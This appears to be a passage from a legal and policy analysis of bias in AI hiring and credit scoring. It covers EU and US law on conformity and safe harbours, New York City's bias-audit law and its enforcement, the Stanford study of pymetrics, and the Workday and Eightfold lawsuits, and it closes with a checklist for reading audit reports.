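The directives make no exception for software that conforms to another law. The AI Act creates a presumption of conformity only with its own requirements, and its preamble leaves people's existing rights and remedies intact. The European Commission's *Recital 63* page states that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't mean its use is lawful under other EU or national law. That recital concerns classification rather than conformity, so it supports the point but doesn't prove it. Still, it would be strange if a provider could make a use lawful by checking its own documentation.

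The applicant's claim would survive even if the Act took priority over equality law as the more specific law, which is the best argument on the other side. *It's complicated* concludes that the Act could prevail on matters it covers, while equality law would still apply to the rest. The Act hardly regulates the outputs of ordinary high-risk systems, so equality law would still cover the claim.

More fundamentally, the argument depends on a conflict between the two laws, because a priority rule is needed only when laws conflict. These do not, since the vendor can examine its data under the Act while the chain avoids unjustified disparities under the directives. Equal treatment is also a right under the EU Charter, which ranks above ordinary legislation. In Test-Achats, the Court of Justice struck down an express exemption for insurers because it was incompatible with that right, so the Court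 is unlikely to read an unwritten exemption into the AI Act.

In James Elliott Construction (2016), a product law case, a builder sued its supplier over stone that had caused cracks in a Dublin building. EU law presumed that construction products made to a harmonised standard were fit for use. The Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind the Irish court when it judged the quality of the goods under general sales law. The reasoning that a presumption that helps a product onto the market doesn't settle every later dispute about it carries over well to discrimination cases, although they raise different issues.

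The conformity file can still matter as evidence. The chain could use any validation study or record of rejected alternatives in the file to justify the score. The file could also help the applicant. If the bias profile shows that the vendor expected and accepted a ratio of 0.67, the chain will find it hard to claim that the disparity was unexpected.

The applicant's main difficulty is getting the file. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but Grozdanovski, who studies the evidence needed to prove discrimination in AI recruitment, notes that it has been withdrawn. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a public equality body that needs documents for its work can request them through the authority that supervises AI products. An applicant without such a body's support has to rely on her rights to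 an explanation and on the ordinary rules of evidence.

Past cases show why access matters. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Napolitano recounts that regulators in the Netherlands and France later found the delivery system discriminatory. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French finding and argued that its system reaches the people most interested in each advertisement. A company that sincerely believes this could write it into its self-assessment.

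### ISO/IEC 42001 and data protection certificates

Companies can already buy certificates from outside assessors, but these certify something other than the fairness of a score.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To certify a company, an assessor checks whether it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. The company chooses which parts of its business to include, so the certificate may not cover the hiring department.

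The standard requires a company to consider fairness but sets no maximum disparity. The retail chain could pass with an impact ratio of 0.67 if it had identified the problem, assigned somebody to it and documented its decision. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. It is good evidence that a company has a process for noticing problems, but weak evidence about any particular score.

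Certification under the General Data Protection Regulation covers a specific use of personal data, such as handling job applications. An accredited body or a data protection authority examines whether the company has a legal basis for the processing, collects only what it needs, keeps the data secure and respects people's rights. The certificate lasts at most three years. Under Article 42, it does not reduce the company's responsibility to obey the regulation, although an authority may take it into account when setting a fine.

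This kind of certificate can reward a company for not collecting the data it needs to check for discrimination. A chain that never collects ethnic data, for example, avoids many data protection risks but can't find out whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic group.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE marking on a hiring or credit score | The system's data, documentation and risk management | The provider | The customer's own cut-off and recruiters, and whether a disparity is justified in law |
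| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An outside certification body | The selection rates of any particular system |
| Data protection certificate | Whether a use of personal data complies with the regulation | An accredited body or data protection authority | Job-relatedness and less discriminatory alternatives |

A company that holds all three has still not shown that its score is necessary for the job.

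### American presumptions and defences

The United States has no general system of conformity assessment for scoring software, but several laws give some legal weight to testing.

Under California's 2025 employment regulations, a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, their results and how the employer responded. It may also consider a lack of testing. Testing is evidence, but it doesn't create a presumption in the employer's favour. If the retail chain tested its model, found a ratio of 0.67 and did nothing, the result would probably count against the chain.

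Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. It was to give companies that met its requirements, including risk management and regular impact assessments, a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. The Act also offered a defence to companies that found and cured a violation while following a recognised framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as one. The text now in force may lack one or both provisions. The presumption applied to the Act's own duty of care, so it would not have defeated a claim under Title VII.

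Texas's AI statute offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the federal standards agency NIST. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem. These protections don't apply to claims over unintended disparities under the state's Labor Code.

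Other jurisdictions impose requirements or bans without offering legal protection to those who comply. The Illinois provision on AI in employment gives employers no defence for having tested their systems, and passing the audit required by New York City's law doesn't protect an employer from discrimination claims.

Federal law has some older defences that come closer to a binding certificate. Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation or opinion of the EEOC, even if a court later rejects it. If the EEOC approved a particular scoring procedure in such an opinion, the employer would have a strong defence as long as it used the procedure as described. The agency rarely issues such formal opinions. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 doesn't qualify, because the EEOC didn't issue it.

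The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a similar defence to lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith. A bank could invoke it for decisions made under the 2026 rule on unintended disparities, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower would reply that the rule merely declines to prohibit such disparities, and that a bank doesn't act "in conformity" with the rule by ignoring them. The bank seems to have the stronger argument while the rule stands, but no court has settled the question.

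Credit and housing law also let a lender keep the results of a voluntary self-test from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violations. However, the credit rules limit this privilege to tests that create new information, such as sending trained people to pose as borrowers. Statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify, so the privilege is little help to a lender searching for a less discriminatory model.

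### The case for and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects an organisation from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Supporters argue that under the present law, an organisation can be worse off for measuring disparities in its own system. If the retail chain measures a ratio of 0.67, it creates a document that a plaintiff can use in court. A competitor that does not measure its ratio has no such document, and its rejected applicants must pay an expert to produce the figures. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the competitor not to measure.

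Lenders have less incentive to search for fairer models now that federal examiners have stopped prompting them to. Legal protection could give companies another reason to search. It would also help small employers, who can follow a published test more easily than they can predict how a judge will weigh their circumstances.

The objection is that a safe harbour protects a company from claims about harm that its test didn't measure. Suppose a law protects any employer whose impact ratios for sex and ethnicity are both at least 0.8, and 800 people apply:

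| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 of 200 (27%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | 116 of 400 (29%) |
| Group B | 62 of 200 (31%) | 38 of 200 (19%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Total | 116 of 400 (29%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 216 of 800 (27%) |

The employer passes both tests with a ratio of 0.86, but women from group B are selected at only 0.61 times the rate of the two most successful subgroups. One of these women could lose her claim because the legislature chose the wrong table, even if the score was unrelated to the job.

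Adding subgroups to the test would fix this example, but the test might still miss a disability, an irrelevant input or an equally good model with less disparity. Companies would also learn to design for the test, as some developers already do with the four-fifths ratio. Senators worried about something similar in 1964, when they refused to protect every professionally developed ability test.

A good compromise would treat testing as evidence without letting it decide the case. California's approach does this by letting a judge credit a serious test and discount a superficial one. A legislature that wants a stronger incentive could reduce penalties for companies that publish their results and promptly correct the problems they find. Applicants should keep the right to challenge the procedure and recover what they lost. That would cost American employers less than they may fear, because Title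 VII already excludes punitive damages for unintended discrimination. The usual remedies are back pay, a job offer or an order to change the procedure, and an applicant wrongly rejected by a certified score needs them as much as any other wrongly rejected applicant.

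## How bias audits have worked in practice

A court can give a company credit for testing its scores only if the tests are sound. New York City has the longest record of compulsory testing. In July 2023, it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What New York City's law requires

Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the details changed several times before enforcement began. The final rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

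The retail chain has to comply if it picks people for interview by score alone, but a competitor does not have to comply if it gives the same score 30% of the weight and gives experience and a written test 35% each.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool sorts people into "selected" and "rejected", the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives them scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

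impact ratio = share of the group above the median / highest such share in any group

The median is rarely the employer's real cut-off. In the retail chain's figures, 55% of group A and 42% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio is 0.67 at the cut-off the chain actually uses, and would be 0.51 if it interviewed only the top 5% of applicants. The more selective the employer, the more the published ratio is likely to understate the disparity.

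The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, and the rates and ratios. It must also tell candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied and may keep using the tool, although someone suing under Title VII could use that figure as evidence. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check whether the score predicts job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the total could become large, but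 only if the city detects the unlawful use.

### Few reports and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study can't show that the other 373 employers, 95% of the total, were breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and some may have decided that their recruiters rely on it too little for the law to apply. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to announce it, so an outsider who finds no report learns almost nothing. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

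The reports that employers do publish are also unlikely to be typical, because an employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.50 has good reason to stop using the tool or to claim that its recruiters never relied on it much.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. In his December 2025 audit, he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those cases were not proven, but the size of the difference suggests the department was missing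 fairly obvious problems.

The auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints. Even a good complaints system would struggle, because applicants often don't know that software screened them. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

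The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department committed to adopting most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a study of how these tools affect employees. There is no public sign that the city has changed the ratios, widened the definition of a covered tool or added a pass mark. The improvements so far are mostly promises about enforcement, and an employer that fully complies still publishes the same limited table.

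A few firms produce most of these tables. AI Audits USA cites a 2025 study which found that Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of the published reports and BABL AI about 16%. If one of these firms adopts a misleading method, a large share of the city's audits will use it.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, provides the best evidence on what an ordinary audit can miss. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Most of the employers are in North America, and more than half have annual revenues above $5 billion.

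An applicant plays 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The study treats the rest as rejected because employers, which receive an average of 2,404 applications per position, are unlikely to look at them.

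About 40% of applicants had stated their race. With all their applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants relative to white applicants, was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled figures and found nothing that called for scrutiny.

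Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as long as at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they applied a standard correction for the false alarms that come from running so many tests. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, out of 772. The corrected counts for other groups were 47 out of 883 for Asian applicants, 6 out of 748 for Hispanic applicants and 4 out of 877 for white applicants.

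| Type of job | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 of 34 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 16 of 115 | 10 of 140 |
| Computing and mathematics | 8 of 48 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| Legal | 2 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| Sales | 2 of 64 | 1 of 68 |
| Office and administrative support | 3 of 41 | 2 of 43 |
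| Other | 0 of 26 | 1 of 28 |
| Not classified | 44 of 425 | 24 of 485 |

The problem was more common in computing and finance than in sales. The results for engineering and law are based on too few positions to support strong conclusions, and more than half of the positions tested could not be classified.

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these two groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

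Sex alone made little difference; women faced adverse impact in 17 positions and men in one. But 44% of the applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. An audit that reported race and sex separately would not have shown how concentrated the effect was.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, slightly overstates their results. It gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, although they are shares of applications, and it says the system "discriminated". The study is more careful. It had no data on whether the scores predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory model existed, so it can't establish that any employer broke the law. It also covers only one vendor, whose games have little in common with software that reads CVs.

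### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Bank | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.93 |

The bank's model turned down 120 people from group B, and the disparity between the groups is large and highly significant (z = 4.0). It almost disappears in the pooled figures because the warehouse has four times as many applicants and treats the groups alike. If the warehouse model had recommended 70% of group B, that group would have had the higher pooled recommendation rate, at 64%.

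In the retail chain's two departments, pooling created a disparity instead of hiding one, so an auditor needs to look at both levels.

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave a similar example in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), in which a model favours a group for warehouse jobs but disfavours it for finance jobs. Such reversals can happen, but only four positions in her data had adverse impact on white applicants, which suggests that dilution by fairer jobs mattered more.

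American law supports using separate figures. The Uniform Guidelines ask employers to assess adverse impact job by job, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* the Supreme Court ruled that good results for some Black candidates did not make up for a test that had excluded others. An applicant to the bank would have an even stronger case than the candidates in *Teal*, because the good results came from another company.

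But New York City's rules allow an auditor to use data that a vendor has collected from many employers only if the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all these data before calculating the ratios. A bank could therefore publish the 0.93 and comply fully.

The rules also let the auditor exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Such a group would have fewer than 20 applications in an audit of 1,000, but could have more than 80,000 in a data set as large as the Stanford one.

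Many employers have good reason to pool results across jobs, because they have too few applicants for any single job to produce a reliable ratio. The sensible answer is to publish the pooled figure along with a figure for each job with enough applicants, and to say which jobs had too few.

### The same people rejected again and again

When many employers buy from one vendor, they may all reject the same person. Among people in the Stanford data who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the overall average, the figure would have been about 3%. In their own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

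For people who applied to ten positions, the figure was 4%. News reports often cite this number, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 20 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people.

Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them when that person applied again, so one poor performance could affect applications for most of a year. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so someone who applied to a second employer could receive the same score.

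Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was no more common there than chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the fictitious applicants sought entry-level jobs and the researchers had to decide which invented CVs counted as the same person. It still suggests that sharing a vendor affects how often the same person is rejected.

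They also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models. Each of the 939 people who were successfully scored was recommended by at least 52 models. But people would have had to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

A bias audit can't detect this, because it compares groups within one data set and does not follow individuals from one employer to another. Discrimination law mostly doesn't cover it either, unless the people rejected everywhere share a protected characteristic. The study also had no measure of ability, so some of them may have been poor candidates for the jobs they wanted.

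### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), a team from Northeastern University tested pymetrics' claim that it removed adverse impact from each model before a client used it. The team inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the eight people who signed the paper worked there. The audit left out whether the games predict job performance. It also left out what happened to real applicants once the models were in use.

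Critics objected to the company paying for the audit and to the audit's scope. A company that commissions an audit can steer it towards a test it expects to pass. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) questioned the product's underlying assumption that the way people play a game can predict how well they will do a job. The auditors defended their independence by saying that they had disclosed the payment and that their contract left them free to publish unfavourable results. They could also fairly say that nobody outside the company would have seen the models without its cooperation.

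The audit's finding was probably correct, but it was a poor guide to what applicants experienced. The later data cover 555 models, compared with the audit's seven. Applicants may also have differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to build the models. Bommasani and colleagues can't tell whether this explains the discrepancy because they did not see how pymetrics developed each model.

The researchers' own agreement with pymetrics was stricter. The company could ask them to remove confidential information during a 30-day review but could not edit or veto the results. It deserves some credit for accepting those terms. Its competitors have released nothing comparable and look better only because nobody can check them. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

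### Mobley v. Workday

A major American lawsuit over hiring software has produced several rulings, but none on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its products, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined him, each saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs and been turned down almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025.

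Judge Rita Lin held in 2024 that the applicants could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because they alleged that it performed screening the employers would otherwise have done themselves. She did not decide whether the claim was true. The ruling still matters to vendors, who had generally assumed that only their customers were exposed to liability. The 2025 order then let the applicants notify others over 40, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

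In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims, citing the appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta, as HR Dive reported. Judge Lin allowed the claims. According to Law360's case tracker, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also allowed claims under California law in June because Workday has its headquarters there, and in July she refused to let the company appeal the age ruling early.

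The current dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the filings, Workday asked the judge on 10 November to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability and to break up the age group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and that people report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The last point would be strong if it survived scrutiny, but these are only Workday's arguments. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

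Workday also argues that two companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures the features separately. That argument may well defeat a class action. It also gives employers a good reason not to rely on a pooled audit of those features, because the more the tools vary between customers, the less accurately an average describes any one customer's version.

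No American court appears to have ruled yet on how much weight a bias audit deserves. The closest ruling is an order of 29 May 2026 in the Workday case on what the applicants may see. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's internal bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results in giving legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The law firm Houston Harbaugh explains that the privilege also covers the code and the results. But Workday had to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, according to a PYMNTS summary of an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

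The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, customers own their data, so Workday lacks the necessary control over the records (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The applicants would have to request them from hundreds of employers.

The privilege ruling follows ordinary principles, and it gives companies some protection when they look for problems. It also lets a vendor publish a favourable audit while keeping a less favourable internal test confidential. A judge asked to give weight to an audit should therefore ask what other tests the company ran, and should be sceptical if the company relies on one result and claims privilege over the rest.

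### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, in a California state court. Their complaint, Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, relies on the federal law on consumer reports and two California statutes, and does not allege discrimination.

Plaintiffs suing Eightfold say the company collects information about applicants from social media and other online sources and sells employers what amounts to a secret report, which applicants have no chance to correct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software may label someone a "team player" or an "introvert" before any person reads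 the application.

The case is now in federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the company makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). No ruling on the request had become public by early December.

If the applicants win, people could see the data behind their scores and dispute mistakes. No bias audit lets them do this. A tool can have an impact ratio of 1.00 and still reject someone because it used data about another person with the same name, since such mistakes don't change the ratio if they are equally common in every group.

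### A checklist for reading an audit report

| Question to ask | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Does the employer use scoring software for which it has published no audit? | Only 18 of 391 New York employers had posted a report, and nobody could tell which of the others should have |
| Has anyone checked the report independently? | The city found one problem at 32 companies where the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones |
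| Is there a ratio for each job? | pymetrics had a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but adverse impact on them in 82 positions |
| Whose applicants are in the data? | A bank may publish a ratio that mostly describes a warehouse |
| Does the ratio use the employer's real cut-off? | The retail chain's 0.67 becomes 0.77 at the median |
| How many people are missing, and which groups did the auditor leave out? | About 60% of pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, and the data in Mobley contained no ages |
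| Are there figures for combined groups? | 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on them, although figures for sex alone looked good |
| Did the auditor study real decisions, and how many models? | The 2021 audit inspected seven models and no results from live use |
| Who paid, who wrote the report and who could stop its publication? | pymetrics funded its own audit, and its staff helped write the paper |
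| Does the report show that the score predicts job performance? | Neither Local Law 144 nor the 2021 audit required this |
| What other tests did the company run? | Workday's internal results are privileged |
| Can applicants see and correct their own data? | The plaintiffs in Kistler say they could not, and no impact ratio would reveal it |
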